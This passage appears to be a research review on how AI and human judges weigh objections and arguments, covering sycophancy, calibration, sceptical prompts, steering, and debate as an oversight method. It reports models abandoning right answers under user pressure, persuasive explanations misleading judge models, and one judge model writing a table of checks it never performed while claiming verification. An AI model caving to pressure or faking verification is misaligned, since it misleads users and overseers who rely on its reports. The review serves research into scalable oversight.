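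A judge who switches answers and remains highly confident has changed their beliefs a great deal. If only two answers were possible, a judge who went from 92% confidence in one to 95% confidence in the other would need an argument that was over 200 times more likely to be made if the second answer was correct than if the first was. Three peers who repeat the same answer and the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

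Measures of confidence can also move in different directions during the same conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several of these measures in small open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed level or rose. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer often rose at the same time.

A measure called P(True) may be more useful. A program asks the model whether its current answer is true or false and records the probability the model assigns to "true". In Qwen, P(True) barely changed when the user asked again, agreed or supplied the right answer. But when the user talked the model out of a right answer and into a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. A program might be able to detect such a fall and restore the first answer. Tran did not test this, and measured P(True) on only 200 questions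 in one small model.

### Giving a model its earlier confidence

*Firm or Fickle* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, confidence-aware response generation, that tries to make models use their earlier confidence by showing it to them. After each answer, a program calculates a confidence score from the model's word probabilities and writes it into the conversation beside the answer. Both are then available to the model when the user objects.

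The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with eight rounds of objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a suggestion of a wrong answer. Average accuracy was 74.8% with the method and 71.3% without it. However, they focused their experiments on questions that a model first answered correctly, and did not report how often it corrected wrong first answers. The improvement could therefore come from the model changing its answers less often, whether they are right or wrong. The objections were also only a sentence or two long and contained no real argument.

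The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of every token, or piece of text, in the phrase "The correct answer: X", which is different from the probability that X is right. If a model is certain of the first four tokens and only 50% sure of X, the score is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. If it is 90% sure of X, the score is 98%. A model that took these scores literally would therefore rate itself as confident in nearly every answer.

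The method has not carried over to newer reasoning models. *Firm or Fickle* tested it on a model that answers without extended reasoning, but *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the method did not help reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. Confidence may predict correctness less well in these models, or the method may not measure their confidence properly.

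Another approach is to correct the confidence at each turn of the conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, first measured how badly objections disturb it. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the gap was 6 points for first answers and 26 points after one objection. On average, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 24% of the conversations where confidence rose. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) likewise finds common confidence measures badly calibrated in conversations where a model gradually receives hints, and calls the task "far from solved" even with its own improved measure.

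Zhang and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from a model's internal activity, at each turn, how likely the model's answer was to be right. This cut Llama's gap after an objection from 26 points to 2, and kept the gap below 10 points in all three models they tested.

A judge needs more than good calibration to know which answers to defend. A network that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for this decision. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. On Llama's trivia answers, the score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200.

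The researchers then developed ConfChat, a method that uses the predicted confidence to change what the model writes. At each step, it scores the five most likely next tokens, giving 40% of the weight to the model's own probability and 60% to the predicted confidence. After the user objects, it also adds the scores from the first answer, which gives an answer the model was confident in an advantage over whatever the user suggests.

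ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% before any objection, and accuracy then stayed fairly steady over later rounds. It did better than confidence-aware response generation, which did better than a written warning to be careful. But favoring confident answers also makes confident mistakes harder to correct, and the researchers reported overall accuracy rather than how often models abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't usually provide, and it slows the model down.

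### Taking the weighing out of the judge's hands

If judges are bad at weighing advice, one solution is to have the human and the AI answer separately and combine their answers with a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer or receiving any advice or arguments.

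The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they paired up people who had answered without AI and worked out the decision the rule would have produced. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's answer as advice.

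The rule was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. In four of the datasets, some people received explanations with the AI's advice, in 16 variations. The rule was more accurate than 11 of these, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three.

Its advantage did not come from preserving correct first answers. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed. Every task had two options, so in each disagreement either the person or the AI was right. The last row is a rough calculation from the averages.

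| | AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases): wrong answers corrected | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases): right answers lost | 20% | 53% |
| Net gain per 100 cases over the first person's answers | about 4.5 | about 8 |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person overturned far more right answers but also corrected twice as many wrong ones. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, the corrections outweighed the losses. Anyone who looked only at how often right answers were overturned would have concluded that the rule made things much worse.

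Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to explain why advice did less well. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to take advice. The rule avoids the problem because it requires people to be good at the task, not at judging advice.

Some of the rule's advantage may come from the extra human opinion, since it calls in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The second person's skill also matters. Pairing the first person with someone from the weakest third of participants gave slightly worse results than AI advice, while someone from the strongest third gave results 6 to 17 points better. A hospital could save its most experienced doctors for the disagreements.

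A fixed rule can also use the AI's confidence in place of a second person. In another experiment with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 20 people an AI's answer along with its probability for every option. These people got 60.5% of the puzzles right, and the AI alone got 60%. A rule that took the AI's answer when its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have got 69.5% right. The researchers calculated this after the experiment from the same people's answers, so the rule needs a fresh test. It would probably do less well on the logic questions they used in a later study, where the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

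### When independent answers fail

When the AI was wrong, the hybrid confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. The second person rejected a wrong AI answer in only 47% of disagreements, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult. These losses didn't outweigh the gains because the AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets, but they might with a less accurate AI.

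It also does badly when people can hardly do the task. All three of its defeats by explained advice came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

This is the chance that both people are right, plus the chance that exactly one of them is right and the AI is too. For the hotel reviews, it is about 69%, far below the AI's own accuracy. People would have to be right about 72% of the time before the rule could beat an AI that is right 87% of the time. When people's accuracy is close to chance, taking more of the AI's advice works better.

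This limits the method's use as a replacement for debate. The debaters' answers cannot serve as the AI's vote, because each debater defends an assigned side. Somebody would have to ask a separate AI for its own answer and trust it without hearing its reasons. The people would also have to answer without help. When only the debaters can see the relevant text, both people would be close to guessing, so the second person's answer would be a poor way to settle a disagreement.

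## Instructions to be sceptical, and room to reason

The hybrid confirmation tree needs a second person for every disagreement. If the judge is a language model, its developer can instead add a sentence to its prompt, which takes much less work. The sentence might tell the judge to be cautious, to work out its own answer first, or not to change its answer without a reason. A developer can easily make a judge accept fewer wrong answers this way, but it is much harder to do so without making the judge reject more right ones.

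### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

Cai and colleagues tested five such sentences with JUPE, the benchmark of image questions they had used to measure how explanations sway judges. Its 180 main questions cover medical images, charts, and pictures likely to make models describe things that aren't there. Another model had proposed the answers, and 96 were wrong and 84 right. Judges gave each answer one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

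Across the 14 judges, every kind of plausible explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by a similar amount: 12.7 points for a plain justification, 13.8 for the answer's original step-by-step reasoning, and 12.5 for a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, threats or appeals to authority. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. How rhetorical an explanation was, as rated by three models, was unrelated to how far it misled the judges. A judge that checks only for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

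Judges sometimes reversed even confident rejections. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" before seeing any explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after reading a plausible explanation. In 23% of cases it switched to "definitely correct". Some of these changes would have happened anyway, but judges accepted only 10% of such answers when the explanation was generic filler.

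Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. On 70 easier questions, the judges got 93.2% right when they answered for themselves. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

### Five one-sentence defences

Cai and colleagues tried the five sentences on ten of the judges. The table gives the results for persuasive explanations. The values in the last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates.

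| Sentence added to the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discrimination (*d*′) | Threshold (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct." | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate." | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
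| "The explanation may bias you." | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| "The explanation may be persuasive." | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| "Summarize the explanation before evaluating the candidate." | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The instruction to be conservative undid about a third of the shift in the threshold. The two warnings and the request for a summary had almost no effect on average. None of the five changed discrimination much, so the judges that became stricter did not become noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

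The two strongest instructions made judges reject more right answers. Compared with judges who read the same explanations without an added sentence, those told to be conservative rejected 3 points more of the right answers, and those told to find their own answer rejected 2 points more. Cai and colleagues present these instructions more favourably by pointing out that judges given them accepted more right answers than judges who saw no explanation, but the explanations caused that increase.

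The conservative instruction led judges to reject 6 more of every 100 wrong answers and 3 more of every 100 right ones, so it raises accuracy only if more than a third of the answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers were right, it would lower the judge's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A sceptical prompt also raised false rejections in debates about computer code.

Another option is to hide the explanation when the judge doesn't need it. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judges who saw no explanation would be right 58.9% of the time, compared with 56.6% for judges who saw one with no added sentence and 58.1% for judges who saw one with the conservative instruction. This option isn't available in a debate, where the judge has to see the arguments.

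The averages hide large differences between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points in Google's Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by 1.0 point in InternVL3.5 8B, another open-weight model. But Gemma also rejected more right answers, 24.8% instead of 9.8%. Its *d*′ was 0.64 both with and without the instruction, so the instruction changed only its threshold. Asking for a summary raised the rejection of wrong answers by 15.4 points in Qwen3-VL 8B and lowered it by 10.0 points in Gemma 3 12B. A developer would have to test any such instruction on the actual judge, with both right and wrong answers.

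The judges had almost no room to follow the instruction to find their own answer first, because the prompt also required them to output only the letter of their verdict, and the researchers had set the commercial models to reason as little as possible. The instruction still seems promising, because the judges usually knew the answers to the easier questions.

### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

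Some prompts tell the model to avoid sycophancy, which means siding with the user regardless of the evidence. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested this instruction on six models, using debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They added an unsupported opinion to each question, such as "It is certainly the case", and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the opinion was reversed.

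Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of how often the model says "yes" when the user leans towards yes to how often it says "yes" when the user leans towards no. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model says "yes" ten times as often when the user leans towards yes. A negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

An instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer made Meta's Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected and disagreed with users more than it did without the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved but were still influenced, though Bhalla and Gligorić also list Opus among the models that over-corrected. The instruction helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when their opinions had the strongest effect.

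A longer prompt worked better. It kept the instruction, added ten worked examples, and had the model answer in five steps:

1. Give a view in light of what the user suggested.
2. Say what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide which side is more plausible on general knowledge alone.
4. Say what the answer would be if the user's assumption were ignored.
5. Give a final answer.

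Bhalla and Gligorić call this counterfactual reasoning, because the model considers what it would have said in a different situation. When users said something was probably true or false, Llama originally scored between 0.71 and 1.55, depending on the phrasing, which means it said "yes" between 5 and 35 times as often when the user leaned that way. With the counterfactual prompt, its score fell to 0.07, or about 1.2 times as often.

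The prompt did not work well for every model. When users sounded certain, Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku scored −0.37, which means it answered "yes" less than half as often when the user leaned towards yes. The examples may have encouraged this, because the model's first-step reply contradicts the user in all ten, although half of the final answers agree with the user.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from imagining the opposite opinion. Models given the plain instruction had to reply with a single word, while those given the longer prompt could write out several steps. Extra writing and worked examples might have helped by themselves.

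A model could also score near zero by ignoring everything it reads. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet evidence for or against the claim in 100 questions, and its answers still responded to the evidence. They did not check the other models. The debate questions have no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the prompt improved discrimination.

Telling a model to resist a specific bias can also backfire. *Beacon* (2025) reports that most models became less accurate when instructed to avoid their most common forms of sycophancy. Llama 3.1 8B, which made most of its mistakes on emotionally framed questions, fell from 88.0% to 78.7% accuracy when told to resist that framing. The published shares imply that the kind of mistake it was warned against rose from about 7.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers.

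### Bare objections and reasoned ones

A debate judge faces arguments, and instructions seem to help much less against arguments than against unsupported objections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two instructions on two small open-weight models. The gentle instruction asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and to point out anything that seemed wrong. The firm one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back.

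The table gives loss rates on questions about science and common sense.

| Model and challenge | No instruction | Gentle instruction | Firm instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user objects | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, user gives an argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, user objects | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, user gives an argument | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

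The gentle instruction prevented most of Llama's losses when the user only objected, but few when the user argued for the wrong answer. The firm instruction did not help Llama against arguments and may have made Qwen slightly worse. Anyone who tested these prompts only with "Are you sure?" would greatly overestimate how well they protect a debate judge.

The instructions also made the models less accurate when nobody was trying to influence them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 35.9% with the gentle instruction, which had protected it best against influence, and to 54.6% with the firm one. Qwen's fell from 67.9% to about 58% and about 52% respectively.

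Shapira and colleagues tested whether instructing larger models not to defer to users also reduced their trust in reliable sources. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, a suggested answer from either the user or a source such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less likely to adopt answers from reliable sources. Instructions that reduced deference to users more also tended to reduce trust in sources more (a correlation of 0.87).

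The models already differed in this way before anyone added an instruction. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus was therefore less discerning than its resistance to users alone would suggest, because it rarely accepted better evidence either. It may have held its first answers with more confidence, or it may have been reluctant to accept suggestions from anyone.

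### Making a model keep its answers

Lee tested the last of the simple instructions, which told a model not to change its answer without a reason. After the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a response before giving its final answer. Since the user gave no reason, a model that followed the instruction should have changed its answer only if it found a reason itself.

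The instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Its loss rate went from 7.9% to 7.3%, and its correction rate from 13.4% to 14.2%. Lee tested the instruction only with responses of up to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words.

Lee also tried to make models keep right answers by steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. The method calculates the average difference between the model's activity when it keeps a right answer and when it abandons one. Adding this difference while the model responds should push it towards keeping its answers. In Qwen3-4B, a strong push cut the loss rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change, because the model had almost stopped changing its answers. Steering had only a weak effect on the larger Qwen3-8B, and on OLMo-2 7B it worked no better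 than a random push.

If the push protects right and wrong answers alike, a program could apply it only to answers that are probably right. This is another form of the confidence gate. Lee's predictor gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 81% of the time, better than the stated confidence of the models Kumaran tested. Yet the gated push raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 point in Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points.

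Other steering experiments have been somewhat more selective. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), Llama 3 8B would agree with a user who preferred cats and also with one who preferred dogs. Steering the model away from agreement reduced this kind of agreement by 89%, while agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. Both had started above 90%. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a model steered towards the character of a sceptic or a judge still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, though 16 is a small test. Neither result shows whether the steered models would still correct their own mistakes.

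In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate giving way to pressure from responding to evidence. They estimated an internal pattern for each, then removed the overlap before steering. This made steering modestly more selective on one set of questions, though not in every model. A similar attempt by Lee produced no improvement.

### Room to reason

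Letting the models write longer responses made a much larger difference than any of these measures. Lee repeated the experiment with the same questions and objection, but raised the limit from 96 tokens (256 for OLMo-2) to 1,024. The table adds *d*′, calculated from the loss and correction rates. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model and questions | Longest response | Loss rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy | *d*′ |
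|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points | 1.79 |
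| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points | 0.35 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points | 0.43 |

The objection clearly raised the Qwen models' accuracy in all three comparisons when responses were long, but left it unchanged or slightly lower when they were short. The changes in OLMo-2 could be due to chance. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B abandoned more of its right answers when it could write more, but its correction rate rose so much that it gained 5.7 points overall. Counting only the losses would have made longer responses look harmful.

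None of the five sentences in JUPE changed average discrimination by more than about 0.04, whereas longer responses raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 in the Qwen models. The questions and challenges were very different, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable, but the kinds of change are. A model that has to answer before it has finished checking can only decide how much to trust the objection, while a model with room to finish can find out whether its first answer was wrong.

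Results from responses that were cut off support this account. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's responses to 256 tokens, the model corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers when it finished responding and 19.3% when it reached the limit first. Part of that gap may arise because harder questions need longer responses.

Some or all of the improvement may come from the reasoning alone rather than the objection. Lee took each model's first answer before it had written any reasoning, so its response to the user was its first chance to reason in writing. Lee reports no experiment that gave a model the same room to write but no objection. A judge that reasoned before its first answer would probably be more accurate at first and have fewer mistakes to correct.

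Long responses didn't remove the danger either. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% confident in. OLMo-2 lost 1.2 points on the ARC questions, though this could be chance. It had started with 76.6% right, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%.

### When more reasoning does not help

Reasoning can correct a mistake only if the judge has something to reason from. A model can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice exam question or rule out the alternatives, but it can't derive a date it never learned by thinking for longer. Tran asked small models for short facts and found that objections without reasons made them abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

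Images seem to pose a similar problem. Cai and colleagues had six open-weight judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, then converted the verdicts to a scale from 0 to 100. When the judges read a plain explanation for a wrong answer, they rated that answer 69.6 on average without reasoning and 73.4 with it. Their ratings of right answers rose too, from 83.3 to 85.6. Reasoning made the judges slightly more lenient overall, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they had misread the image, and more reasoning would not correct that.

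A judge may also use the extra reasoning to convince itself of the argument it has just read. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes this in older models. Step-by-step reasoning led Llama 2 to accept 75.2% of valid corrections from users, but did little to stop it from accepting wrong suggestions, because it tended to find reasons for whatever the user proposed.

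These results favour giving a debate judge room to reason over telling it to be sceptical, at least on questions it can work out. Of the instructions tested against known answers, the request to be conservative mainly moves the threshold, and warnings alone barely move it. The counterfactual prompt might improve discrimination, but it still needs testing on questions with right answers. The instruction not to change without a reason also deserves another test, because Lee tried it only on a model that had about 70 words to find a reason.

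## Demanding evidence the judge can check

Room to reason helped judges on questions they could work out for themselves. On harder questions, an argument may contain a smaller claim that the judge can check, such as that a program fails on a particular input. This suggests a stricter rule, under which the judge switches answers only after independently testing a claim that bears on the answer. If the opponent offers no such claim, the judge keeps the first answer, however convincing the opponent sounds.

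Asking a judge to be cautious in general mostly makes it accept fewer objections, whether or not they are valid. Requiring a counterexample the judge can check is meant to help it tell valid objections from invalid ones, because a correct answer has no real counterexamples.

### What counts as a check

A counterexample is the most decisive kind of checkable evidence. If a program should work for every input, one input that produces the wrong output proves the program wrong, whoever found it. A judge can also redo a calculation, and may find a mistake without being able to solve the whole problem. A quotation proves less, because comparing it with the source shows only that the words are there. The speaker may be lying, or another passage may contradict them. The judge can also consult a trusted source, such as a reference book or a separate model that has read the documents, but the result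 depends on the source's reliability and on how well the judge phrases the question.

An independent test does not rely on examples the advocate chose. Whoever wrote a faulty program has probably made sure it works on the examples in the problem statement, so running those again shows little.

A claim bears on the answer if it is more likely to be true when one answer is right than when the other is. Confirming a fact that would be true either way should not change the judge's confidence.

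Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, and an opponent always presents a supposed counterexample to the judge's answer. A careful judge confirms 90% of real counterexamples and 2% of false ones. A careless judge confirms 70% of real ones and 20% of false ones. The table shows what happens if each judge switches answers whenever they confirm a counterexample.

| Judge | Wrong first answers for which the opponent has a real counterexample | Loss rate | Correction rate | Final accuracy |
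|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 55% | 89% |
| Careless | 60% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| Careful | 10% | 2% | 11% | 81% |

The careless judge corrects nearly as many wrong answers as the careful one, but abandons so many right ones that it would do better to ignore the opponent. The last row shows the rule's main drawback, which is that even a careful judge leaves most wrong answers uncorrected when opponents rarely have anything checkable to offer.

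### Verified quotations

Several debate experiments have used quotations from short stories as evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters, most of them people, argued over a story, and the judge could read only short excerpts from it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same setting with language models as debaters. When a debater marked words as a quotation, a program searched the story for them and labelled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

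Debaters and consultants all had the quotation tool, so these figures do not show how much it helped. Khan and colleagues tested its effect separately, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. Some debaters could use only quotations, some only arguments, and some both. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Consultancy showed the same pattern.

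This is good evidence that quotations helped that judge, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with human judges, 13 of whom (out of the 16 who answered a survey) said they relied mostly on quotations. The comparison also removed the quotations and their labels together, so it does not show how much verification added. Even with labels, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

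Genuine quotations can still mislead. A consultant with the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out those that refuted it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but may not choose well. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A judge who insisted on checkable evidence would have little reason to adopt the right answer in such cases.

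### Claims to check or testimony to repeat

Those debates gave judges information they lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic also helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competitive programming problem or answered a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer defending its answer.

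Unlike in most of the debates and consultancies described so far, nobody had to argue for an assigned side, so the critic's opinion was itself evidence, as an adviser's would be.

The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. On a 100-point scale, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

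The table gives the share of verdicts that were wrong, including when the judge saw only the problem and the proposed answer. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was correct, according to another model that reviewed the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Wrong, judge alone | Wrong, consultancy | Wrong, debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
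|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B, code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B, code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 67% | 53% |

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. In the first pairing, these mistakes fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%, while wrongly rejected right answers stayed at about 3.5%. That judge's *d*′, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was about 1.1 alone and 2.1 after a debate. None of the sceptical sentences tested on JUPE produced nearly as large a change. But the *d*′ of gpt-oss 20B was about 1.85 both alone and after a debate.

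The judges could assess answers accurately without being good at the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but after a debate, its verdicts on the stronger model's answers were right 91.7% of the time.

In the two pairings that gained nothing, the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss 20B, the rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when it saw only the critic's first message. It tended to summarise the critic's claims rather than test them.

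The experiment cannot establish that checking produced the gains, because in both unsuccessful pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even a diligent judge might have learned little from such a critic. Elasky and colleagues argue that a better-informed critic and a judge who checks both matter, but both were missing in the same two pairings, and there were only five pairings in total.

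The judges in the successful pairings were also about as accurate as their critics. They were wrong in 12.1%, 8.3% and 19.3% of cases, and their critics in 10.7%, 9.1% and 21.9%, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. Copying would fail in a debate with assigned sides, where one debater objects to every answer and the judge has to rely on the objection's content.

### One good objection

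Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. More text from the proposer's side did not bring the same benefit. On the code problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer and defence made no clear difference for the Qwen3.5 35B judge and lowered the Qwen3 4B judge's score by 5.6 points.

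A weaker judge may need a longer exchange. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge more than a standard judge, and brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to that of a standard judge without one. However, those debaters were learning from the judge's verdicts, while the debaters in Elasky and colleagues' study received no training.

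A stronger judge gains less from a critic. When the 122B model replaced the Qwen3.5 35B judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge found more of the faults without help.

### Two objections, one of them checked

In one of the programming problems, the program is given two whole numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree of *n* points that branches out from a single root. Each point's subtree consists of that point and everything that branches from it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to *s*. If no such tree exists, the program must report that.

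The proposer's program ruled out any *s* smaller than *n*, but this limit is too low. The root's subtree contains all *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of at least one. The smallest possible total is therefore

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

When Qwen3.5 35B judged the program alone, it worked through the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case. The program seemed to handle them all, so the judge accepted it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum total. The judge rederived it and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should report that no tree exists. But 3 is not smaller than 3, so the program still prints a tree, whose total is 5. The judge then rejected the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests.

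A judge can check the objection with one comparison and one sum, without the skill needed to write a correct program for this problem. The result counts against the program even if the judge doesn't know how to fix it.

The other case involved gpt-oss 20B and a much shorter program. It sets *m* to 1, doubles *m* as long as *m* is less than *n*, and then prints 4 × *m*. The critic pointed to the input *n* = 0, for which the correct output is 1. Briefly tracing the code would have shown that *m* stays at 1, since 1 is not less than 0, and that the program wrongly prints 4.

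The judge wrote out a table of checks without following the code, though anyone who skimmed its reply would have thought that it had checked. In one row, it claimed that the program treats *n* = 0 as a special case and prints 1, but the program contains no such line. The judge then dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The critic had itself made a mistake in claiming that the program would print 0. A judge who checked only that claim could have found it false and stopped there. But the judge needed to determine whether the program's output for the disputed input was right, and could do so only by working through that input.

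### Checks that go wrong

Many of the judges' other mistakes came from checks that were not independent. In at least 89% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, they had adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it instead of against the original examples. On the code problems, 35% to 70% of wrongly accepted programs, depending on the pairing, had passed only tests that the proposer or critic suggested.

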